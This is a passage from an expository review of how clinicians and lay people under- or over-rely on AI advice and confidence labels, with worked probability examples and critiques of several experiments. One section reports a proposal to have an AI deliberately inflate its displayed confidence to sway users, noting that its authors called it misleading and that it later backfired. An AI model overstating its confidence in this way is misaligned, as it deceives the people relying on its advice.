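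Other experiments also found a gap between stated trust and behaviour. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who considered the AI unreliable were swayed by its labels about as much as those who trusted it. Participants in the nurse-dominant pilot rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower for trust than correct ones, on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. The endoscopists who answered a survey after the Barrett's experiment rated the AI's trustworthiness at 3.4 to 3.8 out of 5, depending on the type of case. A hospital relying on that survey would have seen little cause for concern, but the endoscopists as a group had rejected nearly two-thirds of the advice that could have corrected their mistakes.

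## When underweighting AI advice leads to more cautious treatment

Doctors who give AI advice too little weight tend to keep to their original plan, which looks like caution only if that plan was to treat. In an experiment, for example, Danish primary care physicians were more reluctant to drop a planned antibiotic when a negative result came from an AI than when it came from a familiar urine test.

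### What the treatment threshold depends on

A laboratory culture takes two to four days to confirm a urinary tract infection, so the doctor has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before the diagnosis is certain. An untreated infection can spread to the kidneys or the blood. A needless course of antibiotics usually does the patient much less harm, but it adds to antibiotic resistance.

If the probability of infection is p, the expected harm of prescribing is (1 − p) times the harm of a needless course, and the expected harm of waiting is p times the harm of a missed infection. The doctor should prescribe once waiting becomes the worse option, which happens above this probability:

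Treatment threshold = harm of needless treatment / (harm of needless treatment + harm of missed disease)

A doctor who thinks a missed infection is four times as bad as a needless course of treatment should therefore prescribe when the probability of infection is above 20%. At exactly that probability, four of every five patients treated have no infection, but treating them is still justified. For a treatment as harmful as major surgery, the threshold may be far above 50%, and the cautious choice is to hold off.

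Conservatism bias is an error in estimating probability, so it differs from a low treatment threshold, which is a judgment about harms. Doctors can confuse the two by keeping their estimate of the probability of infection high because a missed infection would be serious. They then count the same danger twice, because the threshold already accounts for it.

Doubt can also lower a doctor's threshold for treatment. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, model a doctor who thinks the true probability could lie anywhere within a certain distance of their estimate and who guards against the worst case. With a normal threshold of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this doctor would prescribe once their estimate reached 26%. A doctor who minimised average harm would stay at 30%, so whether 26% is sensible depends on how much weight the worst case deserves.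 To tell a shifted threshold from a biased probability, researchers have to record both the doctor's probability estimate and their treatment decision.

### The same result from an AI and from a dipstick

At the end of 2025, Huang and colleagues surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians from 346 clinics, about a fifth of all such clinics in the country. Each physician read six descriptions of women aged 22 to 35 with urinary symptoms ranging from occasional burning to pain that limited daily life. The physicians estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

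For 193 of the physicians, the result came from a dipstick, a strip that detects signs of white blood cells in urine. For the other 179, it came from an imaginary AI tool that used the patient's medical records and the current dipstick reading. The researchers told both groups that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, meaning that it was positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected patients. The researchers randomly chose which source each physician saw and whether each result was positive or negative.

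On average, the dipstick changed physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points, and the AI changed them by 7.6 points (41%) less. In the AI group, 34% of physicians changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

Both groups had made a first estimate, so attachment to their own answers cannot explain the difference between them, and the source of the advice must have mattered. Physicians who ignored the AI were more likely to write that they distrusted it or could not see how it worked, and their clinics tended to do more consultations by telephone and fewer by email. Their treatment thresholds were similar to their colleagues'. Nobody in the AI group mentioned legal liability, but Denmark rarely penalises individual doctors for mistakes, so physicians elsewhere might answer differently.

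The physicians also weighted positive and negative AI results differently. The table shows the weight they gave each kind of result, where 1 is the Bayesian benchmark, and how that weight would change a starting estimate of 50%.

| | Dipstick | AI | AI, without those who ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a positive result | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Weight on a negative result | 1.12 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
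| Estimate after a positive result (benchmark 67%) | 68% | 65% | 71% |
| Estimate after a negative result (benchmark 25%) | 23% | 35% | 30% |

The dipstick group came close to the benchmark after both positive and negative results. The AI group clearly fell short only after negative results. Huang and colleagues write in one place that the shortfall after positive results was also statistically significant, but their test gives p = 0.127.

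The last column leaves out physicians who barely changed their judgments, which raises the average weight among the rest. The 1.26 therefore doesn't prove that the remaining physicians were enthusiastic about the AI. They still gave much less weight to its negative results than to its positive ones, and the exclusion doesn't obviously explain that gap.

### From a small change of belief to a needless prescription

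Suppose 100 women have symptoms that make infection 50% likely. Ten of the 50 women with an infection and 30 of the 50 without one get a negative result. A woman with a negative result therefore has a 10 in 40, or 25%, chance of infection.

A negative result from this tool is stronger evidence than a positive one, because it divides the odds of infection by three, while a positive result only doubles them. A physician who considers the two equally informative will only halve the odds after a negative result, lowering the probability of infection from 50% to 33% instead of 25%. If their threshold for prescribing is 30%, they will prescribe when they should not.

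The prescription is a mistake by the physician's own standards. A treatment threshold of 30% means that the physician considers one missed infection as bad as 2.3 needless courses of antibiotics. Treating all 40 women with negative results would lead to 30 needless courses. Treating none of them would miss 10 infections, which is as bad as only about 23 needless courses.

In the experiment, the dipstick group prescribed antibiotics in 14% of cases after a negative result. The AI group prescribed them in about 18%, a relative difference of 31% (p = 0.09). The difference was clearer in the 210 cases where a physician had planned to prescribe and then saw a negative result. The dipstick group dropped the prescription in 40% of these cases and the AI group in about 25% (p = 0.037).

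The first comparison is weak evidence, and not only because of its p-value. The AI group also prescribed 4.8 points more often after a *positive* result, although it was no more likely than the dipstick group to start a prescription at that stage. The AI group may by chance have been more inclined to prescribe before seeing any result, which would have raised its prescribing in both situations. The second comparison avoids this problem because it includes only cases where the physician had already decided to prescribe.

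Physicians had planned to prescribe in 18% of the cases with negative results. If they drop 15 percentage points fewer of those plans, they write roughly three extra prescriptions for every 100 negative results. This estimate is imprecise, because the true difference in dropped prescriptions could be anywhere from 1 to 29 points. The patients were imaginary and had no true diagnosis, so no one can say which of the extra prescriptions were needless. But the two results were equally accurate, so they should have led to the same prescribing.

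### Why negative results carried too little weight

Huang and colleagues think that the physicians lacked a rule for interpreting the AI's results. Medical schools teach that a negative result from a highly sensitive test helps to rule a disease out, and Danish doctors learn this about the dipstick in particular. The AI group saw the same sensitivity and specificity but had no such rule. They raised the odds after a positive result by about the same factor as they lowered them after a negative one, as people would if they thought both results were equally informative.

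Fear of missing an infection is another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues reject it because fear should have made physicians respond less to negative results than to positive ones, whereas the two responses were almost equal in size. But without fear, negative results should have had the larger effect, and fear could have reduced it until it happened to match the effect of positive results. Fear would also have to affect how physicians responded to the AI but not to the dipstick, which is possible if they were unsure how far to trust a new tool. The missing rule is the simpler explanation, but the experiment does not rule out fear.

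Some of the physicians' caution about the AI's advice might have been sensible. The AI drew on patients' medical records, and the physicians had already seen part of that history before making their first estimates. Where the AI repeated what they knew, they were right to adjust their estimates less than they would for a new urine test.

However, a second stage of the experiment suggests that the physicians paid little attention to such overlap. They assessed three more women with mild symptoms and saw a dipstick result and an AI result together, which always agreed. The researchers told about half of the physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and the others that it had not. By the Bayesian benchmark, the first group should have changed their estimates by 7.3 points less than the second, but the actual difference was 0.2 points.

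Giving evidence too much weight also led to more antibiotic prescriptions. Among physicians who knew that the AI's result already included the dipstick, 8% prescribed antibiotics for a mild case after seeing only a positive AI result. When they also saw the positive dipstick, which added almost no new information, the rate roughly doubled. A hospital that sees antibiotic use rise after it installs a diagnostic aid therefore cannot assume that its doctors are ignoring the aid.

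Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the AI's cut-off so that positive and negative results are equally informative. If sensitivity and specificity were both 70%, a negative result would lower the estimated probability of infection from 50% to 30%, as a physician who assumed the two results were equally strong would expect. But the tool would then miss 30% of infections instead of 20%, which is a large increase just to make its results easier to interpret. Teaching doctors what a negative result means seems worth trying first.

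### When underweighting leaves patients untreated

Now suppose the symptoms are milder and infection is only 20% likely. The physician's threshold is still 30%, so before seeing any result they plan to wait. A positive result from the same tool should raise the probability to 33%, enough to justify antibiotics. A physician who gives the result half its proper weight raises it only to 26% and sends the patient home without antibiotics.

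Among 100 such women, 16 of the 20 with an infection get a positive result, and so do 32 of the 80 without one. The physician leaves all 48 untreated, including the 16 with an infection. Treating them all would have meant 32 needless courses of treatment, but at this threshold, missing 16 infections is as bad as giving 37 needless courses.

The effect of underweighting on treatment therefore depends on whether the doctor starts above or below the treatment threshold. In the Danish experiment, physicians had not planned to prescribe in 82% of cases, so they had far more chances to miss a treatment than to persist with a needless one. With the AI label, physicians dropped 38% fewer planned prescriptions after negative results. If the label had also reduced new prescriptions after positive results by 38%, there would have been about six fewer prescriptions per 100 positive results, compared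 with three extra per 100 negative results.

The AI and dipstick groups started prescriptions equally often after positive results, in about 19% of the cases where they had planned to wait. The experiment suggests that underweighting AI advice leads to extra treatment, because the physicians underweighted negative results much more than positive ones. If a tool's positive results were more informative than its negative ones, the same failure to distinguish more informative results from less informative ones could lead to less treatment.

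A hospital can check whether underweighting AI advice leads to more cautious treatment if its doctors record a provisional treatment before they see the advice. It can then separately count the planned treatments that doctors kept after reassuring advice and the treatments they failed to start after alarming advice. The total number of prescriptions could stay the same even if both kinds of error increased.

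### Advice that reduces just-in-case treatment

Following AI advice can make people less inclined to treat just in case. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, tested 120 medical students in Wuhan on questions from an 817-question bank for China's national medical licensing exam. Each student answered 20 questions. Each question listed five drugs, only one of which was right, and students could prescribe one or two. They answered alone, then answered again after seeing a recommendation and explanation from ChatGPT 4.0, which was right on 74% of the question bank.

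Wang and colleagues counted every two-drug answer as overtreatment. They also varied how they paid the students, to see whether money affected the result.

| Pay scheme | Two drugs, before advice | Two drugs, after advice | Right drug included, before | Right drug included, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pay for any answer | 24.3% | 16.0% | 56.3% | 77.3% |
| More pay for two drugs | 58.1% | 42.9% | 67.3% | 82.5% |
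| Pay in line with the patient's benefit | 26.0% | 9.8% | 66.1% | 77.5% |

The fall from 26.0% to 9.8% is a 62% reduction, the largest of the three. Patients seem to have gained as well. Each answer earned a donation to a children's charity, which represented the patient's benefit, and the average donation rose under all three schemes.

A second drug could still be worth prescribing, though. The donation was 8 yuan for the right drug alone, 6 for the right drug with a wrong one, 2 for one wrong drug and nothing for two wrong drugs. So adding a wrong drug cost the patient 2 yuan, and adding the right drug to a wrong first choice gained the patient 4. By the formula for the treatment threshold, a second drug was worth adding whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

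One question concerned a woman with an overactive thyroid and a racing heart. A student who thought propranolol had a 50% chance of being the right drug and amiodarone 40% should have prescribed both. After the AI recommended propranolol, the student should have lowered amiodarone's chance to about 6% and prescribed only propranolol. A student who ignored the advice would still have prescribed both, so conservatism bias can lead to overtreatment.

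Few of these students ignored the AI's advice. In about 38% of decisions, their first answer left out the AI's drug, and they then adopted it roughly nine times out of ten. The experiment therefore shows how treatment changes when people accept advice, but provides little evidence about people who resist it. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some students might have dropped a second drug even without advice. Wang, Wei and Xue (2025) planned a new version in a trial registration with the same title, with advice on only half of the questions, which would deal with this problem.

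Later results with practising physicians were similar. *AI support reduces unnecessary treatment and improves accuracy*, a trade-press account of the version Wang and colleagues published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2025, describes 196 hospital physicians who did the same task. AI advice lowered their rate of unnecessary treatment by 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on how they were paid. The reduction was largest under flat pay, so the earlier finding that advice works best when doctors' pay matches patients' interests may not hold generally.

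It is less clear that the advice reduced defensive medicine in the strict sense of treating a patient mainly to avoid blame. Among the students in the later version, gaps in knowledge explained the largest share of unnecessary treatment, followed by money and concern for the patient's welfare, with defensive behaviour last. The AI seems to have worked mainly by settling doubts about which drug was right. A doctor who knows the right drug but adds another for fear of a lawsuit might not respond to such advice.

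AI advice may also lean towards caution itself. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave some patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings to medicines but recommended tests freely. Patients with access received fewer prescriptions and more tests, mainly when their doctors said they were open to patients' views. Doctors who stressed their own authority prescribed much as before.

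## An experiment on high, medium and low confidence labels

People reject correct advice far more often when it carries a low-confidence label. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Fregosi and colleagues in which 184 adults from the general public solved logic puzzles. The task was not medical, so the results may not apply to clinicians. The researchers concluded that poorly calibrated labels make conservatism bias worse. Their results show a strong effect of low-confidence labels, but the design cannot isolate any effect of calibration.

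### The puzzles and the results

Each participant worked through 20 puzzles online, which called for mathematical, verbal or visual reasoning. Each puzzle had five possible answers, so guessing would have given 20% right on average. The puzzles were hard, and people in a pilot study got about 26% right.

The experiment used the human-first order. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the puzzle again with the AI's answer and one of three confidence labels. In English, the labels would read "the system is highly confident", "moderately confident" or "slightly confident". Participants could then change their answer and confidence rating, and they rated how useful the advice was.

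The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a real AI, and made it right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. They called the advice on eight puzzles "calibrated" because it was right with a high-confidence label or wrong with a low-confidence one. They called the advice on another seven "miscalibrated" because it was wrong with a high label or right with a low one. They gave the advice on the other five a medium label to make the AI more believable.

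The table gives the results for each label, with 95% intervals in brackets. The two bias figures are plain odds ratios, so a value of 1 means no bias.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism bias | 0.53 (0.44 to 0.65) | 1.44 (1.11 to 1.86) | 5.96 (4.73 to 7.51) |
| Automation bias | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.62) | 0.07 (0.05 to 0.12) | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) |
| Appropriate reliance | 49% | 43% | 27% |
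| Usefulness rating (1 to 4) | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

High-confidence labels reduced conservatism bias but made participants more willing to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. Even so, participants resisted wrong advice more often than they followed it. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (18–23) on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points (0–4) on the miscalibrated ones.

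### What an odds ratio near 6 means

A ratio of 5.96 means that the odds of rejecting correct advice were about six times the odds of accepting it, with both odds calculated over all answers given under the low label. It does not mean that participants rejected six pieces of correct advice for each one they accepted, or that the label made rejection six times as likely.

The numbers of rejections and acceptances, which can be worked out from the ratios and their intervals, are easier to interpret. When correct advice had a low label, participants who had started with a wrong answer rejected it about 446 times and accepted it about 100 times, a rejection rate of 82%. The rate was about 58% with a medium label and 38% with a high label (202 rejections and 333 acceptances). These participants were therefore a little more than twice as likely to reject correct advice with a low label as with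 a high one.

The same method explains the accuracy results. On the calibrated puzzles, participants corrected about 333 answers by following right advice with a high label, and lost about 25 correct answers by following wrong advice with a low label. On the miscalibrated puzzles, they corrected about 100 answers and lost about 68 correct ones, so the losses offset about two-thirds of the gains.

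### Whether miscalibration itself increased the bias

Fregosi and colleagues also report a conservatism bias of 0.54 (0.45 to 0.66) for calibrated advice and 6.29 (4.98 to 7.95) for miscalibrated advice. They suggest that participants sensed a mismatch between the labels and the quality of the advice, and so kept their own answers.

But conservatism bias can arise only when the AI is right, and correct advice always counted as calibrated if it had a high label and as miscalibrated if it had a low one. The next table shows this overlap, using numbers of puzzles inferred from the published ratios.

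| Advice | Label | Classed as | Bias it can reveal | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Calibrated | Conservatism | 4 |
| Right | Low | Miscalibrated | Conservatism | 4 |
| Wrong | High | Miscalibrated | Automation | 3 |
| Wrong | Low | Calibrated | Automation | 4 |

The odds ratios of 0.54 for calibrated advice and 0.53 for high labels therefore come from the same 202 rejections and 333 acceptances, and those of 6.29 and 5.96 come from the same 446 rejections and 100 acceptances. The ratios in each pair differ slightly only because they also depend on the total number of answers, and the researchers grouped seven puzzles in one case and eight in the other. For automation bias, the totals match too, so the figures for calibrated advice and low labels are identical (0.14), as are those for miscalibrated advice and high labels (0.46).

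The study therefore makes one comparison of conservatism bias but reports it under two names. Participants who took every label at face value and noticed nothing about calibration would have produced the same result.

Fregosi and colleagues also cite participants' higher usefulness ratings for calibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09) as a sign that participants noticed the miscalibration. The gap is small, and about a third of it would arise because high labels were slightly more common among the calibrated puzzles. The rest could reflect some awareness of calibration or differences between the puzzles.

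Calling a single piece of advice calibrated is also a problem, because calibration describes a set of predictions, as in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026). If a well-calibrated program marks 100 diagnoses as 30% certain, about 30 of them will be right, but Fregosi and colleagues' definition would class those 30 as miscalibrated. Users might well reject most of those 30 correct diagnoses, so better calibration would not by itself remove conservatism bias.

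The definition also makes the difference between gains of 20 and 2 points hard to apply to real programs. In the calibrated puzzles, high labels are always right and low labels are always wrong, while in the miscalibrated puzzles the reverse is true. A hospital is unlikely to be choosing between two programs that behave in these ways.

These extremes differ most in how well the labels separate right advice from wrong, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested its effect on 110 people who judged which of four colours was most common in a moving display of dots. In four of the five groups, the AI was right 66% of the time. Among these groups, participants' final accuracy averaged 67% when the AI's confidence scores didn't help tell right answers from wrong, and 78% when the scores separated the two almost perfectly. The fifth group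 also averaged 78%, with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had equally informative scores.

The labels were almost uninformative across all 20 logic puzzles. The advice was right on about four of the seven puzzles with a high label, two of the five with a medium label and four of the eight with a low label.

### When discounting a low label makes sense

Rejecting low-confidence advice may not be a bias. Raees and Papangelis define under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which would cover all 446 rejections. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the user to be right. Li and Steyvers express this as a cut-off, the AI confidence level at which the AI and the user are equally likely to be right. Below it, users who can only choose between their own answer and the AI's should keep their own. The cut-off is lower for less accurate users.

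Suppose a student and a program disagree about 100 patients, and the program labels all its advice low-confidence. If low-confidence advice is usually wrong, the program might be right about 20 patients and the student about 60, with both wrong about the other 20. The student would get 60 diagnoses right by keeping them all, compared with 20 by following the program, but would also reject all 20 correct pieces of advice, a rejection rate of 100% for correct advice.

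Now suppose the program is underconfident and is right about 60 of the patients, while the student is right about 20. The student who keeps every diagnosis still has a rejection rate of 100%, but now gets only 20 right instead of 60. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, so a hospital cannot use it to judge whether the student's caution was sensible. The hospital would need to know how often low-confidence advice is right when it contradicts the user.

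In the puzzle experiment, participants lost accuracy by discounting advice with a low label. On those puzzles, roughly 26% of their first answers and about 31% of their final answers were right, whereas always following the advice would have given them 50%. Their caution was still reasonable, because the label was misleading and they had little way of knowing how accurate the advice was. "Slightly confident" does not correspond to any particular percentage, and the procedure that Fregosi and colleagues describe includes no feedback on whether the advice was right.

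### What an underconfident AI costs

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured the harm from underconfidence by keeping the AI's accuracy fixed and changing only the confidence it displayed. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants practised on 10 photographs and then judged 30 more, all without feedback.

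In each group, participants saw correct advice 882 times in the main task. The group with calibrated scores switched to it 238 times, and the group with underconfident scores only 147 times. Li and colleagues report these results as failure rates of 73% and 83%, but the failures include photographs for which participants had already chosen the right city. People working without the AI got about 35% of the photographs wrong. If participants' first answers here were wrong equally often, then when their first answer was wrong they rejected correct advice about 23% of the time with calibrated scores and about 52% with underconfident ones. The advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the calibrated group and 6.5 in the underconfident group.

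The group with overconfident scores provides a better test of whether miscalibration itself increases conservatism bias. These participants switched to correct advice 236 times, almost exactly as often as the calibrated group. If miscalibration increased the bias, they should have switched less often. Only 26% of the overconfident group and 29% of the underconfident group correctly described how their AI was miscalibrated.

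Miscalibration did affect people's decisions once they knew about it. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those shown miscalibrated scores then described the scores correctly. Participants with an overconfident AI now switched to correct advice only 173 times, compared with 241 times for those with a calibrated AI. They appear to have trusted the AI's answers less, as well as its scores, even though the answers were as accurate as before.

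The warning did not solve the problem of underconfidence either. Participants who knew that the AI was right more often than its scores suggested should have accepted more of its advice. They switched to correct advice 174 times, up from 147, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Longer practice with feedback may work better. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used only an AI's displayed confidence to judge whether its answers were right, and after each judgment they learned whether the AI had been right. In the underconfident version, right answers typically had a score of about 50% and wrong ones about 12%. Participants' accuracy in this version rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 88% in the last ten, about the same as with scores that were not shifted downwards (86%). Another group, for whom higher confidence meant lower accuracy, had more trouble,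 and 44% of them never learned to use the scores well.

These results are encouraging but probably too optimistic for medicine. The scores were unusually informative, and participants had no answers of their own to revise, so they could not show conservatism bias. Doctors also rarely get such prompt feedback.

An AI's underconfidence can also affect how people treat its later advice. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answers were right, with feedback after each bet. After ten ordinary questions, one group saw five correct answers with confidence scores of only 10 to 40%. On the ordinary questions that followed, this group won about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for a group that had seen only ordinary questions. Another group, which had seen five wrong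 answers with high confidence, won 4.0 cents.

By that stage all the groups were seeing the same kinds of scores, so the earlier miscalibration must have caused the difference. This experiment gives better evidence than the puzzle experiment that miscalibration itself can make people use advice badly. But it measures bets rather than rejected diagnoses, and it depends on feedback that shows people the scores are unreliable.

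### Other limits of the puzzle experiment

All 184 participants saw the puzzles in the same order. To avoid putting them off the AI, the researchers included no wrong or miscalibrated advice in the first three puzzles. Participants therefore saw correct advice with a low confidence label only after those three, when they may have been more tired or more sceptical. This could have added to the difference between high and low labels.

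Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so the labels were compared on different puzzles. Average difficulty does not explain the gap in conservatism bias, because where the advice was right, about 26% of first answers were correct under the low label and 27% under the high one. But the correct answer may have been easier to recognise on some puzzles than on others once the AI had supplied it. Each figure is based on only four puzzles, so one or two of these could change it considerably, and the published intervals do not account for this.

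Differences in puzzle difficulty are a bigger problem for the automation bias figures. Where the advice was wrong, roughly a quarter of participants' first answers were right under the low label, nearly 40% under the high label and perhaps half under the medium label. The very low ratio for medium labels (0.07) may therefore be partly due to easier puzzles, on which participants had better reason to trust their own answers.

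All the advice came with a label, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from low labels discouraging people and how much from high labels persuading them. A hospital deciding whether to display confidence would need a comparison with unlabelled advice.

Fregosi and colleagues did not measure risk aversion either, though they suggest it may make people more conservative. Everyone saw all three labels, so differences in risk aversion between people cannot explain the average gap between labels. Those differences could still determine who reacts most strongly to a low label. A doctor who could harm a patient by changing a diagnosis might react differently from someone solving a puzzle.

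### How to separate the label from its calibration

A better experiment would vary the label and its calibration independently. To measure the effect of the label, researchers could fix the cases and the advice, then randomize whether each user sees a given piece of advice marked 30%, marked 80% or unmarked. They should also randomize the order of the cases. Any difference in rejection rates would then come from the display, because the cases and the advice would be the same.

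To measure the effect of calibration, the researchers would need the same label to have a different track record for different users. They could randomly assign users to practise with one of two versions of a program. Advice marked 30% would be right 30% of the time in one version and 70% of the time in the other, while advice marked 80% would be right 80% of the time in both. Users would get feedback during practice. Both groups would then judge the same test cases with the same labels and no feedback.

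If both groups rejected correct advice marked 30% equally often, they would be responding to the number itself rather than to how often advice with that number had been right. If users of the underconfident version rejected less of it, they may have learned to correct for the underconfidence, or they may have come to trust the program more in general because their version was right more often overall. Advice marked 80% can help distinguish these explanations, because general trust should make users accept more of that advice too.

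Such an experiment could be run with 100 users per group. If each user saw ten test cases with correct advice marked 30%, and started with a wrong answer in half of them, each group would provide about 500 relevant decisions. That would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 percentage points in the rejection rate, provided that decisions by the same user were not too similar.

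## Choosing a confidence display and testing it before use

No experiment described here shows a confidence display reducing both conservatism bias and automation bias among clinicians. Most of the experiments tested lay people, and the few with clinicians did not count both kinds of error for each display. A hospital therefore has to test a display on its own users. It can narrow the options first by checking whether the program's confidence is accurate for local patients and deciding whether to show confidence at all, in what form and when.

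### Whether to show confidence

If the program's confidence scores are no higher for correct recommendations than for incorrect ones, users learn as much from a single statement of its overall accuracy as from a score for each recommendation, and they have less to misread.

Clinicians react to confidence scores. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images without the AI and ten with its diagnosis, then three more sets of ten in which the AI also gave a probability for each diagnosis. The AI was right 81% of the time.

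When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians rated their trust 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than for diagnoses without a score (p = 0.023), and their agreement 0.19 points lower (p = 0.005). They also took about 50% longer. Scores of 90% or more made no significant difference to trust or agreement, although the paper's summary says they "substantially increased trust".

The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low ones (p = 0.675). For both results to be right, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first. The two p-values, or the two falls, are most likely in the wrong rows. The paper's conclusion that high scores caused over-reliance is therefore doubtful.

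The lower agreement also does not prove conservatism bias. Clinicians gave no diagnosis of their own before seeing the AI's, so nobody can count how often they rejected correct advice. The images with low scores were probably harder, and the AI was probably wrong about more of them, so clinicians may have been sensible to read them slowly and agree less.

A display can also change how confident users are in their own decisions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict strangers' incomes, first in 40 cases alone, then in 40 with an AI that showed its confidence, and then in 40 alone again. People's confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. The effect was weaker among people who learned immediately whether each decision was right. Something similar may happen in hospitals. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence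 on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents reading mammograms, some residents changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

Either bias could get worse if doctors' confidence shifts toward the confidence the program displays. A doctor who always sees high confidence may become surer of every diagnosis and defend wrong ones more firmly, while a doctor who always sees low confidence may give up correct diagnoses too readily. The income experiment did not test this directly, but it gives hospitals a reason to record users' confidence before the advice appears.

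### Checking calibration on local cases

A program that is well calibrated at one hospital may be overconfident at another with different patients or scanners. Researchers usually check calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort cases into bands by the program's confidence, measure the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of cases the program got right, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of cases.

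Cao, Liu and Huang did this in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) for a program that distinguished melanoma from harmless moles. Adjusting its scores after training cut the error from 0.11 to 0.06. On the 15 images they later showed users, average confidence fell from 88% to 80%, which matched the program's accuracy of 12 out of 15. But they measured the error on only 50 images and used the same images to choose among five adjustment methods, so the 0.06 is probably too low.

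If advice marked 80% is right 80% of the time, a hospital can measure this to within about 8 percentage points using 100 local cases with that marking, and to within about 4 using 400. At 100 cases per level, testing a display with three confidence levels takes at least 300 cases, and more if the program rarely uses one of the levels.

The hospital should also check how often the advice is right when it contradicts the user. For example, suppose advice on whether a bone is fractured is marked 80% and is right 80% of the time. If the doctor is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the advice will be right in only 63% of their disagreements. A doctor who assumes the 80% still applies when they disagree may defer too readily.

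Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, proposed that if people underweight a program's advice, the program can compensate by deliberately overstating its confidence. For example, someone who starts at 50% and gives advice half its proper weight will move only to 67% when the program displays 80%. The program would have to display 94% to bring that person to 80%.

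Researchers collected thousands of responses to advice that was right about 80% of the time, on tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. People changed their answers at all in only 35 to 56% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers used these responses to decide how far to inflate the AI's confidence scores, and reported that people's final answers were better with the inflated scores.

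Inflated scores make both right and wrong advice more persuasive. They reduce conservatism bias by increasing automation bias, and improve average results only because the advice is usually right. Vodrahalli and colleagues warned that the method can mislead users and is not ready for practical use. In the later city-photograph experiment, inflated scores did not make people accept more correct advice, and they backfired once participants knew about them. Doctors who used such a program every day would probably also learn that the scores were inflated.

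### Number, word, colour or range

Verbal confidence labels are easy to read, but the people who solved logic puzzles reacted strongly to them without knowing how often each label was right. A hospital that uses these labels should at least tell users how often advice with each one has been right.

A display can show confidence as a percentage or a frequency. To compare them, Cao and colleagues asked 50 lay people to judge the 15 skin images, first alone and then with the program's advice. One group saw no confidence score, another saw the original percentages, and a third saw the calibrated percentages. The fourth group saw frequencies, such as "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign", followed by how many of those 72 were actually benign (51). Only the frequency group became more willing to switch to the program's answer as the program's confidence rose.

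That is what a good display should achieve, but the evidence is thin, because each group had only about a dozen people and the program was wrong on just three images. The wording was also awkward, because a hurried reader might notice only the 51 out of 100 and think the advice was little better than a coin toss, when the program was 72% sure. "Of 100 moles that the program scored like this one, 72 were harmless" would be clearer. In 91% of their wrong first answers, participants saw cancer where there was none, so rejecting correct advice would usually have led to an unnecessary referral.

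A confidence display should state the chance that the advice is right. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) instead showed a similarity score in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and the AI called any pair above 60% similarity a match. A score of 25% therefore indicated a fairly clear mismatch, although at a glance it looks like low confidence. The scores did not help. Participants did better in a separate experiment that showed only the verdict, though it involved different people.

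Ranges seem even harder to read. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested forecasts of a ward's nursing needs with 16 hospital staff. One version had a shaded band around the forecast that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Staff scored 0.94 out of 1 at finding the days that needed more or fewer nurses, but only 0.38 and 0.31 at finding the days with the most and least certain forecasts, even though a button on the screen explained the band. Their confidence in their own decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. The experiment did not measure reliance or involve diagnosis, but its results do not support showing a range such as "70–90%" beside a diagnosis.

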